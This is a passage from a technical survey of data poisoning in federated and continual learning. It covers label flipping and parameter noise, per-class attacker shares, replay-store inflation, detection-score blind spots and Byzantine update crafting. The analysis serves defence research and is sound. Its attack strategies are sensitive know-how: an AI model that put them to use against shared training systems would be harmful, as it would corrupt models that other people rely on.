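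$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Here $y$ is the one-hot label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each score opposite to its gradient. Suppose the model gives an image of the digit 5 a probability of 0.7 for "5" and 0.2 for "8". An honest client raises the score for "5" in proportion to 0.3 and lowers the score for "8" in proportion to 0.2. An attacker that labels the image "8" lowers the score for "5" in proportion to 0.7 and raises the score for "8" in proportion to 0.8.

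The conflict is concentrated in the output units of those two classes. Jebreel and colleagues trained one client on CIFAR-10 twice, first with correct labels and then with every cat labelled as a dog. The two gradients pointed 115 degrees apart in the cat and dog output units and 18 degrees apart in the other output units. They were less than half a degree apart over the whole network of 11 million parameters.

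Each entry of $p - y$ lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much a wrong label can change the gradient. Gaussian noise has no such limit, because the attacker can choose any $\sigma$. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that the disturbance from wrong labels is bounded for softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, and they measured bounded disturbances in small neural networks too. They also show that under plain averaging, the error that remains after long training grows at most with the square of the share of malicious clients. Error here means the size of the honest clients' gradient on a fixed task, and for a neural network a small gradient does not guarantee high accuracy.

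### Honest and flipped labels add up to a soft label

Suppose every client starts from the same parameters and takes one gradient step, and a share $f$ of the examples of some class sits with attackers who relabel it from $y$ to $\tilde y$. If the attackers' images resemble everyone else's, the average gradient for an image of that class is

$$(1-f)(p-y) + f(p-\tilde y) = p - q, \qquad q = (1-f)\,y + f\,\tilde y$$

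This is the gradient of the loss for a single soft label $q$, which puts weight $1-f$ on the true class and $f$ on the wrong one. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal $q$.

If all attackers use one fixed permutation and $f = 0.2$, the true class gets 0.8 and one wrong class gets 0.2. If they instead flip each label at random among ten classes, the 0.2 is split evenly across the nine wrong classes, which get about 0.022 each. Trinh's attackers fall between these cases because each draws its own permutation. With two attackers among ten clients, two wrong classes usually get 0.1 each, but the attackers have a one in nine chance of picking the same wrong class.

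The table shows the label the model learns. The score gap is the true class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities.

| Malicious share | One wrong class: true / wrong | Score gap | Random flips: true / each wrong | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.90 / 0.011 | 4.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.80 / 0.022 | 3.58 |
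| 0.4 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.044 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.41 | 0.40 / 0.067 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 / 0.90 | −2.20 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0 |

Confidence falls as soon as the attack starts, but the predicted class changes only when the gap between the true class and the wrong class reaches zero. When 40% of the labels are flipped to one wrong class, the model gives the true class a probability of only 60% but still classifies every clear image correctly. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) also finds that wrong labels reduce a model's confidence under the ordinary loss. Accuracy, the only quantity Trinh reports, can therefore fail to show most of the change.

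The points where the gap reaches zero match results on accidental label errors. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with random flips and unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, or 0.9 for ten classes. When all the wrong labels for a class are flipped to the same other class, the limit is one half. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slowly until the share of wrong labels neared the limit.

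Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one and still got 91% accuracy. However, they kept the number of correct labels constant, and found that having too few correct labels does more harm than having too many wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. An attacker who relabels its own data both removes correct labels and adds wrong ones, which matters most for a new class with few examples.

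As attackers flip more labels, the model gets ambiguous images wrong before clear ones. Suppose attackers relabel a fifth of all cats as dogs and leave dogs alone. If 60% of images that look a certain way are cats, only 48% of them now carry the label "cat", so the model answers "dog". An image needs at least a 62.5% chance of being a cat to keep its correct answer. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) did not find that flips between similar classes consistently do the most damage, although this example suggests they should. Relabelling airplanes as birds often did about as much harm as relabelling dogs as cats, even though the unattacked model confused dogs with cats far more often.

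### The share that counts is the share within a class

The soft label for a class depends only on the examples of that class. If $n_{k,c}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ on client $k$, the share that matters under FedAvg is

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} n_{k,c}}{\sum_{k} n_{k,c}}$$

When every client has an equal part of every class, $f_c$ is the same as $f$. Now suppose that two of ten clients are malicious, that only three clients hold a new class, and that both attackers are among them. With equal numbers of examples, $f_c$ is 2/3, or 0.67, although the attackers still make up only 20% of the federation. What the model learns then depends on how they flip:

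- With a shared permutation, the true class gets 0.33 and one wrong class 0.67, so the model learns the wrong answer.
- If each attacker has its own permutation, the true class usually ties with two wrong classes at 0.33 each.
- With random flips, each wrong class gets only 0.074 and the true class still wins.

The seven clients without the new class do not repair the damage. The label for that class is always zero on their images, so their training lowers the model's score for it. If the attackers relabel the new class as "cat", honest clients with real cat images train the model to recognize cats, which does not contradict the false labels on the new class.

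If the three holders are drawn at random from the ten clients, they include both attackers with probability 1/15, exactly one with probability 7/15, and neither with probability 7/15. One attacker among the three gives an $f_c$ of 0.33, and two give 0.67. The average over many classes is still 0.2, but in a stream of 100 classes, about seven would have a malicious share of 0.67, whereas none would in an evenly spread dataset. Attackers who can choose which data to collect could seek out rare classes and reach high shares more often than chance would allow.

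Experiments on static federated learning support the idea that this share matters. Peng and colleagues tested one attacker among ten clients. When they spread the data evenly, the attack barely reduced the accuracy of neural networks on handwritten digits. When each client held one class, every aggregation method they tried gave lower accuracy than the unattacked baseline. In that case, the attacker held all the examples of its class, so $f_c$ was 1, and the model could not have learned that class even if the attacker had been removed.

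*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger contrast with 20 clients, five of which relabelled the digit 5 as 8. The server replaced the plain average with one of four rules meant to resist attacks. With evenly spread data, accuracy on the digit 5 was between 53% and 60%, about the same as without an attack, but it fell to between 0% and 2% when 90% of each client's data came from its own group of classes. Uneven data must explain part of this drop, because accuracy on the digit 9, which nobody attacked, also fell to 0% under three of the four rules.

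### Why new and old classes are exposed

A class-incremental stream, where new classes keep arriving, makes high values of $f_c$ more likely at two points. When a class first appears, it may reach only a few clients, as a new disease reaches one or two hospitals before the rest. After the task that introduced the class ends, most of its correctly labelled examples disappear from training.

*Balancing the Past and Present* (Qi, Meng and Yu, 2025) describes a set-up in which each client keeps a small store of old examples within a fixed memory budget. It reports that when clients choose these examples without knowing what the others hold, some classes end up well represented and others scarce. An attacker can ignore the budget. Suppose ten clients each start with 50 images of a class, then eight honest clients keep five each while two attackers keep all 50 of theirs with wrong labels. The stores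 now hold 40 correctly labelled examples and 100 wrongly labelled ones, so $f_c$ has risen from 0.2 to 0.71 without any new attacker. This assumes that every client trains on all its stored images and that the server weights clients by their number of examples.

Without replay, honest clients have no examples of the old class. If a single attacker saved some and keeps training on them with wrong labels, $f_c$ is 1. The attacker's weight in the average limits how fast the shared model changes, but there are no correctly labeled examples of the class to counteract the change. *PACOL* (2023) confirms on continual learners that an attacker can target one task by poisoning another task's data, and that random label flips are already a strong attack. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) damaged a chosen earlier task by poisoning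 the data of a new one, in models protected by EWC and a similar penalty method. They point out that such methods cannot monitor accuracy on old tasks once the old data is gone. Their specially generated poison takes more effort to produce than flipped labels.

Trinh's experiment probably does not test high values of $f_c$. All clients work through the same ten tasks together, so if each client's data for a task includes all of that task's classes, the malicious share is 0.2 for every class while the clients train on that task.

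### Where a wrong label stays

In static federated learning, the damage from label flipping fades after the attackers leave. Tolpegin and colleagues let attackers take part in only the first 75 of 200 rounds. The model then recovered its accuracy on the attacked class, although a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed another 50 to 100 rounds. Honest clients could correct the damage because they still had images of that class. With only ten rounds per task, as in the Delft thesis, a model may move on before it has recovered, and later accuracy on the old class then depends on the stored knowledge.

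Only the attackers' replay stores contain flipped labels, so those labels disappear when the attackers leave. But if the clients jointly trained a generator to produce images for a requested class, it may produce images of the attacked class with the wrong label, and honest clients will train on these even after the attackers have left.

While the attackers remain, their stored examples act like wrong labels in one shared store. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, studied such a store on a single machine, with random label errors of up to 60%. Accuracy on the first task fell faster during later tasks when the stored labels contained errors. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) reports that, under standard replay, correctly and wrongly labelled stored examples can't be told apart by their loss, so a client that accidentally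 stored wrong labels can't easily find them later by looking for examples the model gets wrong.

In distillation, a teacher copied from the attacked model gives an image of the attacked class roughly the soft label $q$. The student's gradient is then $p - q$, the same as during the attack, but it now comes from honest clients. If the teacher gives the wrong class a probability of 0.67, the distillation term does not reduce it. If honest clients also replay correctly labelled images and give them half the weight in the loss, the probability falls to 0.33 in the next model. That model becomes the next teacher, and the probability falls to 0.17 one task later. Clients that have no old images must run the teacher on images from the current task instead, which carries over its predictions for old classes only indirectly.

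If a client's saved EWC reference confuses two classes, the penalty preserves that confusion as it would preserve noise, and the importance values strengthen the pull towards it. For a weight that leads into the output unit of the true class, importance is proportional to $(1-p_{\text{true}})^2$ when the client computes it with correct labels. This factor is 0.0001 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, but 0.04 if the attack has lowered the probability to 0.8, which makes the penalty on that weight 400 times as strong with the same $\lambda$. Honest clients keep these stored values after the attackers leave. The effect is smaller if clients compute importance after local training, which partly restores the model's confidence in the true class.

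In FedWeIT, an attacker's task parameters stay in the knowledge base after the attacker leaves. Honest clients should give random noise almost no weight, but they may give more to parameters trained on consistently permuted labels, because these can still detect useful shapes and textures. If each client learns its own output layer, it can map these features to the correct labels, so borrowing the parameters may do little harm. Parameters trained on randomly flipped labels would probably be less useful.

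In *ErrorEraser*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared these ways of keeping knowledge, using a single machine and CIFAR-10 divided into five tasks. They mislabelled half the examples in selected tasks and told the model at test time which task each image came from. The table shows percentages for average accuracy on each task just after training, average accuracy on all tasks at the end, and their measure of forgetting. Results with correct labels come first, followed by results with wrong labels.

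| Method | New tasks | All tasks at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 74.9 → 69.5 | 71.2 → 65.1 | 14.5 → 12.1 |
| LwF (distillation) | 77.4 → 68.6 | 74.3 → 63.2 | 9.1 → 13.0 |
| DER++ (replay) | 80.2 → 68.4 | 77.6 → 58.8 | 10.4 → 25.9 |
| HAT (separate parameters) | 74.8 → 54.6 | 69.6 → 55.4 | 15.0 → 1.3 |

Replay went from the best final accuracy to the third best, and its forgetting more than doubled. HAT, which reserves parameters for each task, forgot almost nothing because it had learned much less. The replay result probably overstates the danger in a federated system, both because honest clients' stores contain no flipped labels and because half the labels were wrong, a much larger share than 20%. The results for EWC, distillation and separate parameters show that wrong labels can reduce accuracy even without a corrupted replay store.

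### Memorised labels, thin margins and weaker features

A network can learn a label permutation as a rule that also applies to test images, but it can fit random flips only by memorising individual images. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that networks readily memorise such labels and that common safeguards against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, do not prevent it. But memorisation takes time. In work that Priebe and colleagues discuss, correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training and wrongly labelled ones dominate it later.

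These two stages have opposite effects on the generalisation gap. Suppose that 20% of the labels across all clients are wrong and that the classes are easy to tell apart. A model that has learned only the soft label always picks the true class, so it matches 80% of its training labels and gets 100% of the test images right. Its training accuracy is therefore lower than its test accuracy. If it then memorises every training label, training accuracy rises to 100% while test accuracy can only fall. Gaussian noise instead tends to lower both accuracies together.

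A small score gap also makes an old class easier to forget. Suppose learning a later task lowers the true class's score by 2 relative to the highest-scoring other class. A model that gave the true class a probability of 0.99 and the only other class 0.01 had a gap of 4.6 and still answers correctly. A model trained with a fifth of the labels flipped to one wrong class had a gap of 1.39 and now answers incorrectly. The attack can therefore seem to have no effect on the current task but cause extra forgetting later, even if the attackers have left by then.

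Wrong labels can also damage features, the patterns that hidden layers detect. When Cao and colleagues used wrong labels in the first task only, the model still did worse on later tasks with correct labels, and its attention maps highlighted backgrounds and bodies more than animals' faces. The maps are only illustrations, but the loss of accuracy shows that the harm spread beyond the mislabelled task. Kim and colleagues found, at various error rates, that features learned from images without labels eventually gave better classifiers than features learned from the faulty labels.

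Part of this may be slower learning. At the start of training on ten classes, the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The average gradient for the true class's score is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 with correct labels, but 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 if a fifth of the labels are wrong, and −0.23 if two thirds are. Rolnick and colleagues describe the same effect as a smaller effective batch size, since the gradients from wrong labels largely cancel and leave a weak signal. A continual system whose tasks end on schedule can't make up for this with more rounds, as a static system can.

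### Many local steps and deep networks

The soft label is exact only when clients average after every step. FedAvg clients take many steps between averages, and each client's model moves towards that client's own labels. Suppose that, in a simple model, averaging the parameters also averages the score gaps, honest training raises the gap on a clear image to 5, and attackers with one shared rule lower it to −5. With $f = 0.2$, the averaged gap is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. If there is only one rival class, this gives the true class a probability of 0.95, so the model is more confident than the soft label predicts.

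On a hard image, though, the wrong class can win when attackers hold only a fifth of the weight. If honest training reaches a gap of only 1 while the attackers' training still reaches −5, the average is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The threshold of one half therefore does not hold for every image when clients train for a long time between averages. Longer local training also gives attackers more time to memorise random flips. On a single machine, *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) shows that plain cross-entropy training overfits wrong labels in its later stages.

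Data from Tolpegin and colleagues show a loss that the soft label does not predict. By default, five of their 50 clients were attackers and each round used five clients, so a round with any attacker usually had exactly one, a share of 0.2. When attackers relabelled airplanes as birds, the final model recognised 82.5% of airplanes if the last round had no attacker and 73.9% if it had at least one. The unattacked model rarely confused the two classes, so ambiguous images can hardly explain the difference. Each client trained for a full pass over its data, which was long enough for an attacker to move its copy of the model far from the shared one, which the honest clients had almost finished training.

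In deep networks, averaging the parameters does not average the scores. Two clients that start from the same model can reach solutions whose average behaves unlike either, particularly if the clients hold different classes. The soft label still gives the direction of the first step, but it can't reliably predict the averaged model's accuracy.

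## What theory proves about poisoned task sequences

An attack that does little harm in one task can still matter if its effects add up over a hundred tasks. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, work out which attacks a continual learner can withstand as the number of tasks, $T$, grows. They study a single learner whose training data an attacker alters. They don't include federated averaging or parameter noise, but their central calculation extends to both.

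### The learner and the attacker

The learner starts task $t$ with the parameters $w_{t-1}$ and chooses new ones by

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\; \Big[\, L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}) \Big]$$

The first term, $L_t(w)$, is the average loss on the task's examples. The second penalises movement away from the old parameters, with the matrix $H_t$ setting the strength of the penalty in each direction. If $H_t$ is zero, the learner fits only the new task, while a very large $H_t$ keeps the parameters close to their old values. In linear regression, choosing an $H_t$ that adds up the information in all earlier tasks' data is equivalent to EWC.

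Before the learner trains, the attacker may add a perturbation $\eta_t$ to the task's inputs and labels. Its total expected squared size, over the whole dataset, must not exceed a budget $M$. The attacker knows the current model and the current data, which is more than either noise or label flipping requires. Both sides then compete over one quantity:

$$\min_{H_t}\,\max_{\eta_t}\; \mathcal{R}_t(w_t)$$

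The excess risk $\mathcal{R}_t$ is the model's expected loss over all tasks so far minus that of the best single model. The attacker gains exactly what the learner loses, so the game is zero-sum. Neither side can compute $\mathcal{R}_t$ because the old data are gone, so Hu and Duan use a second-order approximation instead.

They describe an attack by three properties:

- The number of poisoned tasks, $K$. An attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, written $\Theta(T)$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed number however long the sequence runs, written $O(1)$.
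- The budget per poisoned task, $M$. It is unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to $T$, written $\Omega(T)$, and bounded if it grows more slowly than $T$, written $o(T)$.
- The mean. An attack is shifted if the perturbation has a non-zero mean given everything the attacker knew when choosing it.

| Poisoned tasks | Budget | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence (Theorem 3.1) |
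| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee of convergence (Theorem 3.1) |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Converges with a detection defence (Theorem 4.4) |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Converges, faster with a special penalty (Theorem 5.3) |

Convergence means that the excess risk falls to zero as $T$ grows. These growth rates describe very long sequences, so they can't distinguish a bounded budget from an unbounded one in an experiment with ten tasks, like the one in the Delft thesis.

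### Why some frequent attacks succeed

Theorem 3.1 states that there are problems on which no choice of $H_t$ guarantees convergence in the first two rows, even if every task comes from the same distribution. The proof uses a learner that estimates a single number $w^*$. Each task supplies one observation, $w^*$ plus ordinary noise $\varepsilon_t$, and the learner takes a weighted average of that observation and its old estimate. With weight $c_t$ on the old estimate, the error $e_t = w_t - w^*$ follows

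$$e_t = c_t\,e_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,(\varepsilon_t+\eta_t)$$

Suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ in every task. To remove its initial error, the learner has to keep giving weight to new observations, and its average error then approaches $\Delta$. If $w^*$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is 2, the poisoned data look exactly like honest data from a problem where $w^*$ is 5. Poisoned data are even harder to identify in real task sequences, because honest data also shift from task to task, and a learner that rejects every shift can't learn anything new.

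If the attacker adds noise with mean zero and variance $M$, the final error contains a weighted sum of the noise terms, with weights that add up to about one. The learner does best with equal weights of $1/T$, which leave a variance of $M/T$. With $M = 10$, that is 0.1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 1,000. If $M$ grows in proportion to $T$, the variance doesn't fall.

Hu and Duan summarise the theorem as a limit that applies when an attacker poisons a fixed proportion of the tasks, but in their proof the attacker poisons every task. If only one task in five carried the shift, the learner could compare it with the other four, and the proof does not rule out a defence based on that comparison.

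### Rare attacks: comparing neighbouring tasks

When attacks are infrequent, the learner can try to spot the poisoned tasks and skip them. A large update is poor evidence of an attack, because an honest task also causes a large update when it corrects damage from an earlier attack. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification removes this ambiguity.

1. The system keeps its last three models, and so its last two updates, $w_{t-1}-w_{t-2}$ and $w_t - w_{t-1}$.
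2. It multiplies each update by a matrix, chosen so that the influence of the older model $w_{t-2}$ cancels when it subtracts one result from the other. The length of the difference is the detection score, $d_t$.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, either of the last two tasks could be the poisoned one. The system therefore discards both $w_t$ and $w_{t-1}$ and goes back to $w_{t-2}$.

In the one-number problem, the matrices become ordinary factors, and the score simplifies to the difference between the two tasks' errors:

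$$d_t = \left|\frac{w_t-w_{t-1}}{1-c_t} - \frac{c_{t-1}\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})}{1-c_{t-1}}\right| = \big|(\varepsilon_t+\eta_t)-(\varepsilon_{t-1}+\eta_{t-1})\big|$$

In an example with $w^*=0$, $c=0.5$ and no ordinary noise, the attacker shifts task 5 by 8. Without a rollback, the estimate goes from 0 to 4, then to 2 and 1 as honest tasks correct it. The updates are +4, −2 and −1, so the honest tasks also seem to disturb the model. The scores for tasks 5, 6 and 7 are 8, 8 and 0, so by task 7 the attack no longer affects the score, although the estimate is still off by 1.

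The formula also misses some attacks. A shift shared by two neighbouring tasks cancels out, so an attacker who applies a constant shift from the first task onwards never raises the score.

Theorem 4.4 proves that the defence works in linear regression when all tasks share the same true parameters and the attacker changes only labels. The threshold comes from the size of the ordinary noise, and the learner uses the EWC form of $H_t$. The excess risk is then of order

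$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\, T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm during the whole sequence. The data must also be informative, which means that a fixed proportion of the tasks tells the learner something about each direction. Ignoring constants and $\epsilon$, ten poisoned tasks give $K^2/T = 1$ in a sequence of 100 and 0.1 in a sequence of 1,000. If a tenth of all tasks are poisoned, the same ratio rises from 1 to 10, so the bound is useless against a persistent attacker.

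The exact method also stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters. For a network with 11 million parameters, that is more than $10^{14}$, so large models need an approximation that keeps only the diagonals of the matrices.

### Frequent noise: protecting the weak directions

Skipping poisoned tasks does not help when almost every task is poisoned. If the noise is bounded and has mean zero, clean data eventually outweigh it, but a clever attacker can slow this down. Each task's data determine some combinations of parameters precisely and others poorly, and noise does the most damage to the poorly determined ones. Hu and Duan's robust-feature defence adjusts its penalty to account for this.

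1. It splits the parameters into directions that the learner can treat separately. The closed-form solution assumes that these directions are the same for every task.
2. For each direction, it calculates how far noise in the labels would move the model.
3. It strengthens the penalty along the most sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. These directions form the "protected set".
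4. It uses the ordinary penalty for all other directions.

A stronger penalty also slows learning from honest data, and the solution to the game balances this slowdown against the harm from the attack. Calculating this solution requires the variance of the ordinary noise, $\sigma^2$, and an upper limit on the attacker's budget.

Theorem 5.3 compares this defence with EWC in a special case where the protected set stays fixed. Let $\tilde\gamma_j$ be the amount of information each task gives about direction $j$. Under EWC, the attack adds at most about $\max_j M/(T\tilde\gamma_j)$ to the excess risk, so the weakest direction alone sets the rate. With the defence, the bound for the $J$ protected directions is about

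$$\frac{M+J\sigma^2}{T\,\big(\sum_j f_j\sqrt{\tilde\gamma_j}\big)^2}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of the remaining error in direction $j$. Both bounds fall as $1/T$, so the defence improves the constant and not the rate.

How much the new bound improves on the EWC bound depends on the share $f_j$ of the error in each protected direction, which the theorem takes as given. Suppose two protected directions have information 100 and 1, with $M = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $T = 100$. The EWC bound, including ordinary noise, is about 0.11. The new bound is 0.004 if the error is split equally between the directions, but 0.10 if 99% of it lies in the weak one.

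### What the experiments tested

Hu and Duan tested both defences on image classifiers. They shuffled the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and split each set into 100 tasks of 500 images. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for CIFAR-10, while for CIFAR-100 they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen, pretrained vision transformer.

In the test of infrequent attacks, the attacker poisoned ten of the 100 tasks. On CIFAR-100, it added 10 to each of the 768 features of every training example. The detection score peaked at every attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a run without an attack. EWC alone and iCaRL, a replay method, both improved more slowly. iCaRL stored five examples per class for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10, and it did better than EWC because these examples were clean.

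The CIFAR-100 attack was so large that it provides little evidence of whether the score would catch a subtle one. Its total squared size was 38.4 million per poisoned task, compared with a budget of 2,000 in the test of frequent noise. In that test, the attacker aimed zero-mean noise at the most sensitive directions in every task. The robust-feature defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC, and iCaRL did worst this time. The defence also beat EWC in 500 simulated runs of a regression with eight parameters and ten tasks.

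None of these experiments used label flipping. The tasks were also random samples from one dataset, with no new classes or domains, so training on later tasks could repair damage from earlier ones.

When the tasks differ, a single poisoned task can do lasting harm. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and applied an ordinary image corruption to one class of the third task. With a distillation method, final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When they trained on all the classes together, the same corruption changed accuracy on the other tasks' classes by less than one point. A single poisoned task is the least frequent attack possible, so the guarantee for infrequent attacks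 depends heavily on the assumption that all tasks share the same solution.

### Label flipping in this scheme

Changing a one-hot label from "5" to "8" alters two entries by 1, so the change has a squared size of 2. The attack is bounded because flipping all 500 labels in a task uses a budget of 1,000, however many tasks there are. It is also shifted, because even independent random flips among ten classes lower the true class's entry by 1 and raise each of the others by 1/9 on average. Clients that flip labels in every task therefore belong in the table's first row, where the learner has no guarantee of convergence.

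Averaging with honest clients weakens the shift but does not remove it. If every client solves the one-number problem and a share $f$ of them add $\Delta$ to their data, the error of the server's average approaches $f\Delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 2$, the shared model settles 0.4 away from the true value, however many tasks follow.

A lasting error of this kind does not necessarily lower accuracy. If a fifth of a class's labels are flipped to one wrong class, the model's loss on a clear image stays at 0.22 instead of falling to zero. This counts as a failure to converge, but the model still predicts the right class. The theorem is about loss, while the experiments on federated systems mostly report accuracy.

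Unlike Hu and Duan's learner, a federated server receives a separate update from each client and can compare these updates within a single task. The impossibility proof relies on poisoned data looking like honest data from a different problem, so its argument fails if most clients are honest and have similar data. The argument still partly applies when clients hold different classes, because an unusual update may then come from an honest client.

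### Why parameter noise is harder to average away

Added Gaussian noise has mean zero and a fixed variance, which seems to put it in the table's last row, among the attacks a learner can outlast. But Hu and Duan's attacker puts noise in the data, where the learner multiplies it by $1-c_t$. A client that sends noisy parameters adds its noise after training, so nothing reduces it on the way in, and the error becomes

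$$e_t = c_t\,e_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,\varepsilon_t + \xi_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the noise in the averaged model, with variance $s^2$. If honest clients train to the minimum in every round, each round removes the previous round's noise. Only the noise from a task's last round then enters the model from which the next task starts, so there is one such term per task.

The table gives the variance that the attack leaves after 100 tasks, as a multiple of the variance it adds in each task. The values follow from the two recursions.

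| Weight on the old model | Noise in the data | Noise in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| $(t-1)/t$ (equal weight for every task) | 0.01 | 33.8 |

Equal weighting works best against noisy data but worst against noisy parameters. A learner that relies more and more on its old model averages out errors in the data but also preserves the noise attackers have put into that model. Even a learner with no memory keeps the full noise of the latest round, so the error can't converge to zero.

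The learner can still limit the damage. If ordinary observations have a variance of 1 and the attack adds 0.01 per task, the best constant weight on the old model is about 0.9, and the total variance settles at 0.105. However many tasks the learner sees, it is never more accurate than it would be after about ten clean ones. In a large federation whose attackers draw their noise independently, $s^2$ is small, so the total variance settles at a small value.

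Replacing parameters with noise is a shifted attack because it also shrinks the average by a fraction $f$. With $f = 0.2$ and equal weights for every task, the estimate falls to 4% of $w^*$ after 100 tasks.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can use poisoned data to achieve the effect of any corrupted gradient in personalised federated systems that learn accurately given enough honest data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that the attacker does this by generating random inputs and labelling them with the model it wants the system to learn.

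However, the translation changes the size of the attack. In the one-number problem, moving the trained parameter by $\xi_t$ requires changing the data by $\xi_t/(1-c_t)$. If every task has equal weight, the data noise must have variance $s^2t^2$, which grows faster than $T$. Parameter noise with constant variance therefore corresponds to data noise with unbounded variance, which moves the attack from the last row of Hu and Duan's table to the second.

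These calculations cover linear models with a quadratic penalty. Hu and Duan's theory does not cover replay, which they use only for comparison, or the average of several deep networks.

### Attacks designed to cause forgetting

Random noise and random label flips do not depend on what the model has learned. Earlier studies on single machines examined how much more damage an attacker could do by designing the poison. In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) drew an almost invisible frame around 1% of the digit images in later tasks and labelled them all "0". An EWC model's accuracy on the first task, whose test images also carried the frame, fell from 88% to 10%, while its accuracy on the other tasks barely changed. The model had learned to answer "0" whenever it detected the frame, so the result does not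 show that it had forgotten ordinary digits.

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) made models forget unmarked images. The attacker uses the model's parameters to reconstruct rough versions of old training images, then adjusts the new task's images so that training on them raises the loss on the reconstructions. A malicious federated client already receives the parameters it would need for this attack.

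They compared the designed changes with uniform random noise under the same limit on the change to each pixel. The table gives their results for EWC on CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Forgetting is the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Change to the last task's images | Forgetting | Accuracy on the last task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 68.3 |
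| Random, up to 0.1 | 5.1 | 67.0 |
| Designed, up to 0.1 | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| Random, up to 0.3 | 12.2 | 57.5 |
| Designed, up to 0.3 | 29.1 | 25.5 |

Small random changes had almost no effect, while designed changes of the same size more than doubled forgetting. A stronger EWC penalty reduced the effect only slightly and made the model much less accurate overall. This noise was in the images, so the figures do not measure the effect of parameter noise.

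Simple label flips can do more damage than deliberately altered images. In *PACOL*, the attacker either put mislabelled first-task digits into the last two of five tasks, or made small changes to those tasks' own images and kept their labels correct. When poison made up 5% of the training data, an EWC model's accuracy on the first task fell from 63% to 33% with flipped labels, but only to 56% with altered images. With a replay generator, it fell from 93% to 17% with flipped labels and to 83% with altered images. The flips were weaker on CIFAR-10, where poisoning 3% of the data lowered the replay model's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

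Designed images had the advantage of being harder to detect. On a subset of the digits, one simple outlier filter caught 98% of the flipped examples and 8% of the designed ones. A federated server can't run such a filter because it never sees the clients' data, so an attacker there has less reason to give up label flipping, the stronger attack. The attacker would still need to have kept examples of the old task, and honest clients' updates would dilute the effect. None of these experiments measured that dilution, because they all ran on a single machine.

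## Experiments on ordinary federated learning

In static federated learning, both attacks lower accuracy while the attackers take part. A server can filter out large Gaussian noise fairly easily, but label flipping is harder to detect. A model attacked with flipped labels usually recovers once the attackers leave.

### The first tests of Gaussian noise

The earliest work studied a method similar to FedAvg, in which each worker sends the gradient from one batch instead of a model trained over many steps. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average withstands even one malicious worker. The attacker decides what the average should be, multiplies that by the number of workers and subtracts everyone else's gradients. If nine honest values add up to 9 and the attacker wants the average of all ten to be −5, it sends −59. To do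 this, it must know what the other workers sent. An attacker that sends random noise doesn't need to know this, but it can't choose the result.

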